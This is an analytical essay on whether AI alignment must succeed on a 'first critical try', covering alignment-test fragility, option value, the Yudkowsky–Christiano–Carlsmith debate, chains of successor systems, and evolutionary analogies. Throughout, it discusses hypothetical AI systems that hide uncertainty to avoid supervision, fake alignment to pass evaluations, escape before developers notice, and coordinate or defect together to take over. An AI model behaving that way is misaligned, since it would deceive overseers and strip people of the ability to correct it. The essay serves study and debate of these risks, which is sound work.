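Language models carry some usable information about their own uncertainty. Plaut and his colleagues tested 15 of them on multiple-choice questions and found that the probability a model assigned to its answer helped predict whether the answer was right. In a second study, they told 12 models working on 144 simulated tasks to quit if they could not rule out harm. Average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Plaut concedes that the models may have responded more to the general call for care than to the option of quitting.

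An agent that does not share its designers' aims might hide its uncertainty to avoid supervision. Plaut agrees this is likely, and presents asking for help as part of training, with the agent designed to be unsure of its objective so that it has a reason to ask. Training would then have to produce that uncertainty and preserve it as the agent becomes more capable.

If no mentor is available, the agent may be able to decline to act. Liaw and Plaut (2026) proved, as Plaut reports, that such an agent can learn with slowly growing regret by exploring outward from familiar situations. They assumed that declining is always safe, that situations arrive independently, and that rewards change gradually with distance from the familiar. A cliff edge violates the last assumption. Plaut names learning from close calls as an open problem, partly because a near miss and a fatal crash can arise from almost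 identical situations.

### How a catastrophic agent can pass an alignment test

Developers might instead test an agent's values before releasing it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models this mathematically. In the model, people assign a value to every possible state of the world, and training gives the agent values of its own. The test guarantees that the two sets of values are close. After release, the agent makes the states it values most ever more probable as its power grows. Its values count as catastrophic if, in the limit of unlimited power, this pushes human value to its lowest possible level.

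In the simplest version there are finitely many states, and the test limits the share on which the agent and people disagree. Suppose an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a collision. The agent agrees on the first three but values the collision at 1, so it sets the switches for a collision. As long as people consider no state perfect, one misjudged state is enough for a catastrophe. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so even a test that guarantees 99.9 percent agreement allows one misjudged setting. If people consider some states perfect, a catastrophic agent has to misjudge all of those and at least one more, so the test can be less strict.

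In a continuous world, no limit on disagreement is strict enough, because an agent's values can match human values almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the worst state. A third version guarantees that the agent cares about everything people care about, but the agent may weigh those things differently. A restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may then serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

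These results add to the problem of rare faults that tests miss, because a powerful optimiser goes to whichever state it values most, which may be the rare exception. Cross and colleagues prove only that catastrophic agents can pass the test. They do not estimate how often training would produce one, and they describe the spike as unnatural. Their model also has no stage where people notice things getting worse and intervene, so it describes a critical try and applies much less to systems that developers can still correct. Cross and colleagues suggest designs that optimise less hard, such as an agent that picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the best.

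### The value of waiting

Economists began studying irreversible errors through decisions about land. A government that floods a valley for a dam cannot easily restore the valley, but one that waits can still build the dam next year. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that a planner who expects to learn more should count losing the choice as a cost of building. The value of keeping the choice open is called *option value*.

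Suppose a new system is safe with probability 0.8. Releasing it gains 100 if it is safe and loses 300 if it is not. Waiting one period would reveal whether it is safe, but a gain received then is worth 0.9 times as much.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now; a mistake is permanent | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 | 20 |
| Wait, then release only if safe | 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 | 72 |
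| Release now; a mistake can be undone for 20 | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 | 76 |

A developer who compared releasing now only with never releasing would release, since 20 is more than nothing. Waiting is worth far more if a mistake is permanent. If the developer can undo a mistake for 20, or for any amount below 40, releasing at once is the best choice.

Waiting is valuable here only because it reveals the truth. If the developer learned nothing, it would face the same gamble one period later, worth 18 instead of 20. If the developer has a chance s of learning the truth, waiting is worth 18 + 54s, which exceeds 20 when s is above about 4 percent. In Heaven or Hell, s is zero however long the agent waits.

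A safe test could replace waiting. If it cost 5 and immediately identified every unsafe system, testing and releasing only what passed would be worth 75. The value would fall to 45 if half of all unsafe systems passed and to 15 if all of them did, which is less than the value of releasing without a test. Testing would be better than waiting only if the test caught more than 95 percent of unsafe systems. The calculation also assumes that no competitor releases an unsafe system during the wait, an assumption that poses a problem for proposals to slow development.

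## The argument that the first dangerous system must be right

A safe test helps only if it catches most of the unsafe systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks no safe test of a superintelligence could do that. He gave his reasons in *AGI Ruin* (2022). In a passage that Carlsmith (2024) quotes in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Yudkowsky traces most of the danger to the need to get alignment right on the "first critical try". He writes that researchers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems but cannot learn from an error that kills everyone. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed.

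The argument has four premises:

1. At some point an AI system, or a group of them, will be able to disempower humanity if it tries.
2. Until then, developers can test only systems that lack this ability.
3. A system with the ability can recognise that it has it, and may then behave in ways it never showed in tests.
4. If such a system turns against people, nobody will be able to correct it and try again.

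Developers therefore cannot fully rehearse the most important test. Their methods have to work the first time, in conditions where nobody has tried them. Writers on AI risk call a position from which AI could disempower humanity a *decisive strategic advantage*. The first critical try comes when a system first reaches that position.

The conclusion does not establish how likely failure is. Carlsmith, a philosopher, compares the situation to drinking from a new bottle of water. The first sip is a critical try because the drinker could not learn from being wrong if the bottle contained deadly poison, but bottled water is so rarely poisonous that this is no reason to worry. Showing that the first critical try with AI will probably fail requires two further claims. The first is that alignment is hard, and the second, which is the subject of much of the debate, is that developers can learn too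 little about the dangerous system from tests on weaker ones.

### Before and After

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) divide AI development into two periods. In the first, which they call Before, no AI system is powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist being aligned. In the second, After, a superintelligence or a set of them could kill everyone if they preferred to. Developers must align AI in the first period, and the alignment must still hold in the second. According to a review of the book in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about future machines and not about any system that exists today.

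Their example is a plan to make Bob, a co-worker, the dictator of a country. To be careful, his backers first make him mock dictator of his town and watch whether he abuses the position. Bob behaves well. But the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the real post, so he has good reason to behave well whatever his intentions. A real dictator can order the army to intimidate parliament, an option Bob never had during the trial in the town.

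An obvious response is to make a weaker model believe it has a chance to seize power, and train it not to take the chance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on a model dumb enough to be fooled, and that a model told it has a weapon is in a different situation from one that has built a weapon and understands it in detail. Developers might also try to read the model's internal states and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. That would require a theory of how its mind works, and nobody could test the theory on a model able to seize power without taking the risk the theory was meant to remove. If the model had meanwhile built smarter successors, the theory would have to cover them too.

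They compare such a theory to Newtonian mechanics, which passed an enormous number of tests. The few signs of trouble were small, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but anyone who used the theory to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would have failed.

The argument may not need the premise that a system recognises its opportunity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, points out in a comment on Yudkowsky's later essay *Irretrievability* that a system might behave differently After without deciding to. Once many copies of it are running a research programme, they will meet ideas and arguments that no test contained, and some of these may change its goals. He compares a system that does decide to behave differently to a space capsule whose software contains a variable that is always 1 in tests and 0 only when astronauts are aboard.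 If engineers could not read the code, no number of test flights would show them what the capsule does when the variable is 0.

These examples show that a test Before differs from the real situation After, but not by how much. People face the same problem when they entrust one another with power, and they do not rely only on judging character. Carlsmith observes that no human today could take over the world without other humans' cooperation. He suggests asking how much of our comfort with powerful people comes from their good motives and how much from limits like this one, and whether those limits would still apply to AI.

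### One war, many battles

Yudkowsky returned to the argument on 4 May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence), because he thought critics kept misunderstanding it. One of his examples is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. They had underground railways and air conditioning, and he thinks they would easily have held in the First World War. The French command left gaps where it expected the terrain to slow an attacker. It calculated that a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the forested Ardennes, giving France time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through faster than that, under air cover, and France fell, with no chance to go back and extend the forts.

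He then imagines a French official in 1929 who denies that the country has only one try. The official says that French soldiers will fight German soldiers many times, and that France will not be defeated whenever one soldier is killed. Yudkowsky calls this a *fallacy of composition*, the mistake of assuming that a whole has the properties of its parts. A company can redesign an athletic shoe as often as it likes, but an ordinary start-up that runs out of money is finished. In the same way, AI developers may recover from many errors and still have only one try at superintelligence.

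This is a good answer to anyone who denies that there is a critical try, but a weaker one to someone who expects the many small failures to prepare developers for it. A start-up that has redesigned its shoe ten times is more likely to survive than one that could never redesign it, even though it still gets only one try at staying in business.

The history is also more complicated than the essay suggests. One commenter on *Irretrievability*, citing the military historian Bret Devereaux, explained that France built the line to push any German attack north into Belgium, where the French army could meet it in one decisive battle. By that account, the forts worked as intended, but the army lost the battle. Another commenter replied that war games had exposed the danger in the Ardennes and the high command had disregarded them. The case is therefore a fair example of planners who trusted a wrong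 estimate and could not run the campaign again, but a poor example of a defence that passed its tests and then failed in use. France's allies also fought on after the defeat, and France was free again within five years, whereas humanity would have no allies left if a superintelligence disempowered it.

Germany also had only one try in 1940, and its plan worked. Another commenter concluded from this that having one try does not by itself make failure likely. In a war, each side needs only to make fewer blunders than the other, but a spacecraft has no opponent whose mistakes might save it.

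Someone else asked whether an AI system attempting a takeover would also be on its first try, with no experience. It might be, but some commenters thought that an AI system could survive several failed attempts, especially if people did not notice them, while people could not survive one successful takeover. Some also worried that early, clumsy attempts would make the danger look ridiculous, while later systems learned from them what to avoid.

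In the discussion, one reader asked what calling AI "one-shot" adds if every threat of extinction is irreversible. The best reply was that a try is critical if the attempt itself is likely to prevent further attempts. An asteroid on course for Earth sets a deadline, but if the first mission to deflect it fails and there is still time, engineers can study what went wrong and launch another. A misaligned superintelligence could itself stop people from building a better one.

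### Experiments without retries

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accused Yudkowsky in 2022 of conflating the claim that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they cannot learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. The first does not imply the second, since developers might fail many times with weak models and learn from each failure.

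Yudkowsky denies that he holds the second claim or ever wanted developers to work everything out from pure theory. One of his defenders compared the exchange to one in which Alice asks whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, and Bob answers that she is forgetting that selling paintings brings in money. Alice already knew that and was asking whether they would make enough. Another reader went back to the 2022 list and judged Christiano's paraphrase only a mild exaggeration, because the list was so negative about what developers could learn from weaker systems.

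SpaceX's first Starship exploded in 2023, and Yudkowsky used the failure to argue that the company's owner, Elon Musk, was not fit to run an AI company, where the first attempt would have to succeed. In a discussion soon afterwards, one commenter supposed, for the sake of argument, that deploying a powerful AI system safely is exactly as hard as launching a rocket with twice the thrust of any before it and having it fly correctly the first time. The commenter then asked how much getting it right the first time would add to the cost. An extra ten percent would be manageable, the commenter thought, and a doubling would be a problem but far from doom. Only an increase of about tenfold would require solving a hard political problem. The explosion gave little evidence about the size of the increase, because SpaceX had chosen to learn by launching and had made no great effort to avoid a failure.

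Another participant replied that reliability gets expensive quickly, guessing that cutting the chance of failure from 10 percent to 1 percent could take ten times the budget and time. The participant also said that engineers depend on feedback for anything new. The first commenter agreed, and repeated Christiano's point that a team can run experiments before a launch even if it cannot retry the launch itself.

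We could in principle measure cost, but asking about it assumes that money can buy the missing knowledge. Yudkowsky does not think it can at present. He imagines asking an aerospace engineer to build a contagious virus that stops people from ageing, using the methods that get spacecraft to Mars. The engineer refuses because those methods start from a design that ought to work for well-understood reasons, and nobody has such a design for the virus. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers understand their models even less well than biologists understand ageing. If so, spending more on testing would mostly show that the system was not ready.

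Carlsmith agrees that there may be a critical try but points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in conditions that are less dangerous but similar enough to learn from. He thinks much of the worry about AI is that developers will have no such conditions, and he separates this from the fact that they cannot retry. In a 2025 essay he restated the core of the problem as generalization without room for mistakes. He also notes that success may not depend on skill. A developer might release a model without knowing whether it is only pretending to be aligned. If ordinary training never produces that kind of pretence, the release would be safe, but the developer would still have taken a frightening risk.

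### When no single system can take over

The premise that some system will gain a decisive strategic advantage covers several situations, and Carlsmith separates four.

| Kind of advantage | What it means | Prospects for avoiding it, according to Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without the cooperation of any other | People can avoid it by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to each agent |
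| Coordination | A set of agents could take over together, and they are able to coordinate | Harder; people would have to depend less on AI agents to restrain one another, or prevent them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | People would lose control if a set of agents all sought power within a short period, even without coordinating | Harder still, since preventing coordination would not be enough |
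| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single agent gains the power to take over alone. But they might need a superintelligent defender to stop a superintelligent hacker, and another AI system to check work that no human understands. The agents that keep any one agent in line could then together have enough power to take over. Carlsmith sees some ways around this. AI tools that do not pursue goals of their own could do part of the work, as could technology that favours defence and whose properties people can verify. The agents might also have no private way to communicate.

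Agents could still seek power at about the same time without a plan. A war or natural disaster might make it easier for all of them at once, or one agent's rebellion might persuade others to join in the hope of sharing the gains. If one agent escapes six months before another, people may have dealt with the first before the second acts, but they are unlikely to manage that if the gap is only a few days.

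Yudkowsky and Soares object that having superintelligences police one another would also have to work the first time. Yudkowsky adds that systems able to bargain well with one another would reach a settlement that suited them, and would have no reason to spare people unless some of them cared about people. The arrangement would indeed be a critical try, but its odds could be much better than those of relying on a single system. If a takeover needs three agents to defect, and each independently has a 0.1 probability of defecting, the chance of a takeover is 1 in 1,000. If the three share a flaw from similar training, the chance could be close to 1 in 10. The agents' independence matters more than their number, as it does with separately written versions of a program.

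People might also lose control without any AI system gaining such an advantage. A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested that the most likely early failure is a process that people could stop but do not, such as handing over more and more decisions to AI systems because they decide faster. The systems might gain the kinds of power in the table only later. On that view, keeping every agent weak would remove only part of the danger.

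### If the danger arrives gradually

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that there will be a sudden critical point. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new methods. On this view, no single release decides the outcome, and people can correct mistakes along the way.

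Carlsmith also thinks the line between Before and After may be blurred, because there might be a succession of systems, each somewhat more likely than the last to succeed at a takeover attempt. But this does not remove the critical try. If the chance of success rises from 1 percent to 90 percent over ten generations of models, people face ten risks of different sizes and may not know how large the current one is.

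Yudkowsky answers the argument from gradual change with his example of the French official, who expects to learn as the Germans cross the border one battalion at a time. The invasion was gradual, but France could not rebuild its defences between one battalion and the next. Another commenter argued that someone who fears a nuclear bomb will ignite the atmosphere gains nothing by first testing one a tenth as powerful, then a fifth, and so on, unless they can learn something about the large explosion from the small ones.

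Gradual development therefore helps only if early systems show the faults that would make later ones dangerous, and people can correct those faults faster than new ones arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption mainly concerns the second condition. Slow adoption would not help with a fault that appears only in a system able to take over. A commenter who drew on forecasting research thought that events that look unique usually resemble earlier ones in some useful way, so Yudkowsky would need to show why one future step is different from all those before it.

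### A chain of successors

Developers could perhaps avoid a single large leap by aligning a system only slightly more capable than those they understand, having it help align a slightly stronger one, and so on up to superintelligence. Each step would be small, so most of what they learned at one step should carry over to the next. The essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2026) describes this as the plan of every AI company and argues that it could fail even if alignment is fairly easy.

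The title refers to AI researcher Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which has the steam engine at the easy end. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, has said that developers are in the steam-engine world if they only need to train away behavioural faults that are easy to detect, and that he does not expect them to fail there. The essay replies with the history of steam power. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and later inventors improved it. In 1769, after four years of work, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle. He left out brakes, which pumps had not needed, and reportedly drove it into a wall. The mistake was easy to correct, but nobody could have corrected it if the crash had killed everyone.

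In the essay's main scenario, developers successfully align a model not quite powerful enough to be dangerous, then scale it up. Their methods fail on the new model in ways they could fix with some tinkering, but the model is clever enough to pass the evaluations that caught its predecessor, and it escapes before they do. In a second scenario, developers know how to align the system but skip the work because a competitor is close behind.

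A small step would have to be small in the new faults it introduces, as well as in how much it changes the design. Cugnot's boiler may have differed little from those in the pumps, but his machine could move, so it had a problem with brakes that no pump could have had. A slightly more capable AI system might likewise gain its first real chance of taking over. Yudkowsky has made a related point about deception. Suppose the faults that superintelligence would bring are listed in the order they appear, and the tendency to fool developers comes about halfway down. Half the faults would then first appear in systems that were already deceiving the people looking for them.

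Readers of the steam-engine essay raised several objections. Some took Olah's scale to measure the total effort that alignment needs, so that a problem with no second chance would already count as harder than a steam engine. Others thought the essay showed that a chain could break and then concluded, without further argument, that it probably would. One reader imagined an imperfectly aligned early system that wanted to be aligned and treated its remaining faults as bad habits to break. The reply was that such a system would correct itself towards whatever goal its developers had given it. If they had meant human flourishing but given it something slightly different, it would pursue the wrong goal ever more accurately and would resist being corrected.

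A chain of handovers also multiplies critical tries. If each of ten handovers succeeds with probability 0.95, all ten succeed with probability 0.60, or 0.90 if each succeeds with probability 0.99. Commenting on *Irretrievability*, Kokotajlo roughly estimated the chance of success at about two-thirds if the only difficulties were a single critical try and ordinary over-optimism. He expects several such tries, and even two independent ones at those odds would make failure more likely than success. Taking into account the poor understanding of AI and the pressure to race, he puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90 percent if companies keep to their present plans, but lower overall because governments might step in. In several war games his group has run, mildly superhuman AI systems told company chiefs that they could not reliably align the next generation, and the chiefs told them to go ahead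 anyway.

The multiplication assumes that each step is as risky as the one before. If the aligned systems get better at aligning their successors, the total risk stays limited however long the chain is. If the first handover fails with probability 0.1 and the risk halves each time, the chance that every handover succeeds never falls below about 0.81. Yudkowsky accepts something like this when he writes that, above some threshold of ability, a system could easily align the next one. He would count it as a victory if we had a data centre full of aligned AI "geniuses" who could stabilise the world and would notice if they were unable to align their successor. He doubts that merely having geniuses would be enough, so for him the hard part comes before the threshold.

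It is just as uncertain whether aligned systems could do the early work. One reader, who had hoped the essay would discuss this, listed three likely objections. Capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, so developers would have to hold back capabilities while the safety work caught up. A system good enough to solve alignment might also have to be aligned and highly capable already, which would make the plan circular. Or the useful results might arrive only after the systems producing them had become too powerful to stop.

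### How much the lessons carry over

One commenter, whom others in the thread called Ryan, thought that both sides could agree on almost everything so far. As he read them, Yudkowsky's critics accept that there will be a first critical try and believe that earlier experiments can prepare people for it. He said the remaining disagreement was quantitative, about how much would transfer from those experiments to the critical try, and that the essay offered no argument that could determine the amount.

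Sam Marks, an AI researcher whose earlier criticism came up in the same thread, restated his view in similar terms. He expects some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and thinks that probability depends heavily on how people prepare with weaker systems. They can do alignment research on those systems, use them to do further research, and strengthen the world's defences. How much this preparation helps depends on the time available, how well people use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. The process repeats for a limited number of rounds, until a catastrophe occurs or people can hand over to AI systems that will manage the rest properly. Marks complains that Yudkowsky explains how such preparation might fail but rarely engages with the best reasons for expecting it to work.

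Marks and Yudkowsky could both accept the earlier formula for safe tests but choose different values for transfer, or for the share of faults that no safe test can reveal. Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting low transfer are also reasons to think this share is large.

Yudkowsky bases his own estimate on a comparison with spaceflight. He thinks the change from a safe AI system to one that could kill everyone must be greater than the change from a test chamber on Earth to actual spaceflight, where probes still failed even though physicists understood the conditions well. He also compares it to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. These comparisons make a large difference plausible, but they do not show which lessons from the safe system would no longer apply. A borrower's honesty with ten dollars is weak evidence of what he would do with a billion,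 but his skill at arithmetic would probably carry over. Similarly, a method of detecting deception might carry over better than a record of good behaviour, because a dangerous model has a reason to behave well in tests but may be unable to hide every internal sign of deception.

Kokotajlo puts much of his remaining hope in methods of that kind, which try to read what a model is computing. If they worked, developers could catch a dangerous plan early and turn an irrecoverable failure into a recoverable one. Someone accepted that the methods might work but replied that the company would carry on anyway to keep a rival from catching up, and would fail at its next attempt.

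### Which premise each side rejects

Yudkowsky and Soares accept all four premises and think transfer will be too low to save anyone who proceeds with present methods. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the opening premise, at least if it means that some system will reach a decisive position before society has had time to adapt. Carlsmith thinks people might be able to keep any single AI agent from reaching such a position, but finds it harder to see how they could keep AI agents from holding one collectively. Anyone who hopes to fool a strong model with realistic tests is assuming that another premise is false, the one that says the model can recognise its opportunity.

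Christiano and Marks can accept all four claims, but they reject the further claim that people learn too little from weaker systems. Supporters of a chain of successors reject it too, if the steps are small in the ways that matter, but they must also believe that companies will stop when a step goes wrong.

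## Evolution as a search with very many tries

Natural selection is the largest known process of trial and error. It produced eyes, wings and human brains without a designer, and most of its tries failed. Some writers on AI take it as evidence that trial and error can produce intelligence, so engineers should be able to produce it too. Others take it as a warning, because selection rewarded human ancestors for passing on their genes, but people care about many other things as well.

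### Failures that kill an organism but not a population

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich start from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, their differences must affect survival and reproduction, and offspring must inherit those differences. Any population that meets these conditions will evolve, whether it consists of bacteria or computer programs.

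Each organism is in effect one try. New variants come from mutations, which are random changes in DNA, and from the mixing of parents' genes. A mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be useful. Natural selection improves designs over repeated tries without anyone diagnosing the failures. When a gazelle with a weak heart dies young, nobody examines the heart or works out how to strengthen it, and the gazelle's genes just become slightly rarer.

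Evolution can work without diagnosing failures because each one does little harm to the population and the tries run in parallel. A cod can lay millions of eggs, and the population holds steady if two of them, on average, grow up to breed. But searching blindly has a drawback, which Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) describe in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* with a common metaphor, a landscape in which height stands for fitness. Selection pushes a population uphill, so the population may get stuck on a low peak if every route to a higher one leads down through worse designs. An engineer can get past this problem by working on a prototype that doesn't function yet.

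A population can recover from the death of an organism, but extinction permanently ends a lineage, including whatever useful traits only that lineage had. Selection offers little protection against extinction, since it favours whatever has worked so far, and it can even cause it. In a discussion of the essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, one commenter imagined a gene with two effects. Its carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but each copy of the gene makes every member, carrier or not, reproduce slightly less. The gene spreads until every member has it, even if the species then dies out.

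Life has continued because there are many lineages and they rarely all die of the same cause. This is a biological case of Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice, and like the rule, it gives no protection against a disaster that reaches every part at once.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment that lets researchers rerun evolution on a small scale. He founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone, identical except for a harmless genetic marker in half of them. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes how researchers move 1 percent of each population into fresh liquid every day, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample. The frozen bacteria stay alive, so researchers can later thaw them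 and start again from that point.

The populations have mostly changed in the same direction. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, a typical population became about 70 percent fitter than its ancestor over 50,000 generations, while two typical populations differ in fitness by only a few percent. All twelve also lost the ability to live on the sugar ribose.

The liquid contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and about thirteen times as much citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. Shortly before generation 31,500, some cells in one of the twelve populations began to use the citrate weakly. After generation 33,000, descendants that used it well took over, and the population grew several times larger. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) report in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that none of the other eleven populations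 had evolved this ability after 30 years.

Citrate use may have needed one extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or earlier mutations in that population may have made the final step possible. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested this by replaying evolution from frozen samples. If one rare mutation were enough, bacteria from every period should have been about equally likely to produce citrate users. None appeared among 8.4 trillion cells descended from the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. Later clones produced them significantly more often, though still very rarely.

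The original population produced about 500 million new cells a day, or roughly 2.4 trillion by the time citrate use appeared. In the replay, the researchers tested more than three times as many cells from the ancestor, and none evolved to use citrate. By the rule of three, the ancestor's rate of evolving citrate use was probably below about 1 in 2.8 trillion cells.

The formula for N tries assumes that every try has the same chance of success. In this experiment the chance depended on earlier mutations, and repeating the first step trillions of times did not replace thousands of generations of accumulated change. Nobody could have identified the useful earlier mutations when they occurred, because they did not yet involve citrate. A project that discards its intermediate work after each failure may therefore lose useful progress that nobody has recognised.

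The long wait also depended on the conditions. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, found that the ability to use citrate evolves quickly if researchers select for it directly. Lenski's bacteria had glucose to live on, and Leon and colleagues link the wait to competition among the bacteria, which had to ease before citrate use could become established. The experiment therefore shows that a search can take a very long time to find something if the conditions do little to favour the first steps towards it, rather than that citrate use is hard to evolve in general.

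In the same population, bacteria that could not use citrate later died out after living beside those that could for more than 10,000 generations. In *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, researchers reran that part of the history from earlier, frozen bacteria to find out why. Although the lineage was lost from the flask, the researchers could recover it from the frozen samples, an archive that wild species have not had.

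### How much searching produced intelligence

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated how much computing it would take to produce intelligence by rerunning evolution on a computer. They left out everything before the first nervous systems, reasoning that a machine with a power supply does not need to evolve the chemistry of cells.

They began with the number of neurons alive at one time. There are about 10^19 insects, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, that makes 10^24. Adding the other animals brings the total to about 10^25. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. Simulating one neuron might take anywhere from about one operation a second, in a very abstract model, to ten billion in a very detailed one. To fit a billion years of this into a single year, Shulman and Bostrom concluded, a computer would have to perform between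 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second. The best supercomputer of the time managed 10^16. (The inputs they list actually multiply to 10^34 at the low end.)

Over the whole year, their range is about 10^38 to 10^51 operations. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a similar calculation for a report on when transformative AI might arrive. She multiplied 10^25 operations a second by 10^16 seconds to get 10^41, which she called the evolution anchor.

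An engineer might need far less than evolution did, because natural selection was not directed at intelligence. Much of it went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they saw no way to tell which. That uncertainty makes the estimate of little use as a forecast.

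Developers of language models have since taken a shortcut that the calculation did not consider. They train their models on human writing, which is the product of minds that evolution had already built. Their progress is good evidence that nobody has to repeat evolution's search, but poor evidence about how long that search would take from scratch.

### Why one success says little about the odds

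All these estimates count the tries on one planet, and Earth may have been lucky. Shulman and Bostrom contrast the possibility that intelligence evolves on most planets with life and the possibility that it takes so much luck that only one such planet in 10^1000 produces it. In either case, anyone who asks how likely intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. This is an *observer selection effect*, which arises when only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Nobody on Earth can count the planets where intelligence never appeared, whereas Lenski could count the eleven populations that failed to use citrate.

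Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this setup and find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

According to the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from everyone who exists. Everybody is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 percent are if it landed tails, so finding yourself in one of those rooms makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is evidence that many people exist. Before you looked at your room number, this would have made tails a hundred times as likely as heads. The two effects cancel, so you should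 consider heads and tails equally likely.

Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. Hardly any evidence could outweigh this. Even if everything biologists knew made it a trillion trillion times more probable that intelligence evolves only by rare luck, someone who accepted the assumption should still happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that this is false. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will object to drawing such a confident conclusion with almost no empirical evidence.

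Under the self-sampling assumption, we can learn more from the evidence, provided the selection effect does not guarantee that we would observe it. Observers must find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but they need not find clever animals on distant branches, and on Earth we do find them. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses use tools and have good memories. Crows and elephants are also clever, and their lines separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago. This suggests that evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system is not exceedingly hard, but the steps before and after may have been. Nervous systems may have evolved only once, and no other living species has reached human-level intelligence.

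Timing provides another clue. Suppose people have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and you hear only from those who succeed. In their accounts, a lock that would normally take a hundred hours and one that would take a million years will have taken about the same time, since both must have opened within the hour. You therefore cannot tell how hard the hard locks were, but you can infer something about how many there were, because the more there are, the closer to the end of the hour a successful person is likely to finish.

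If evolution needed n very unlikely steps in sequence, the chance of completing them within a time t is roughly proportional to t^n. Humans appeared after about four-fifths of the time for which Earth can support life. Among planets where intelligence evolved, the share on which it arrived at least that early is therefore about 0.8^n, which is 0.51 for three steps, 0.21 for seven and 0.01 for twenty. So there were probably not dozens of such steps, though any one of them could have been almost impossibly hard.

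The same correction applies to catastrophes. If everyone had died, nobody would be left to observe it. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weaker evidence of safety than an equally long failure-free record at a factory, where somebody would have been left to report an explosion.

### Whether natural selection missed its target

Selection favours *inclusive genetic fitness*, which measures how well an organism spreads its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, has used human evolution as a warning about AI. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because they enjoyed it, and both habits led to children. When humans came to understand reproduction, they invented contraception instead of adopting genetic fitness as their goal. Alignment researchers call it *inner misalignment* when an optimisation process produces a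 mind with goals other than the one it optimised for. Soares expects something similar if an AI system's abilities suddenly leap ahead, which he calls a sharp left turn. Behaviour that looked aligned before the leap would turn out to have depended on the old conditions.

Evolution's outcome gives little reason to think that developers with only a few tries will fail, because the number of tries was hardly the problem. For nearly all of human history, a person who enjoyed sex and a person who wanted to spread their genes would have behaved in much the same way, so further tries under the same conditions could not have separated the two motives. In the earlier model of safe tests, this corresponds to a fault that cannot appear until conditions change.

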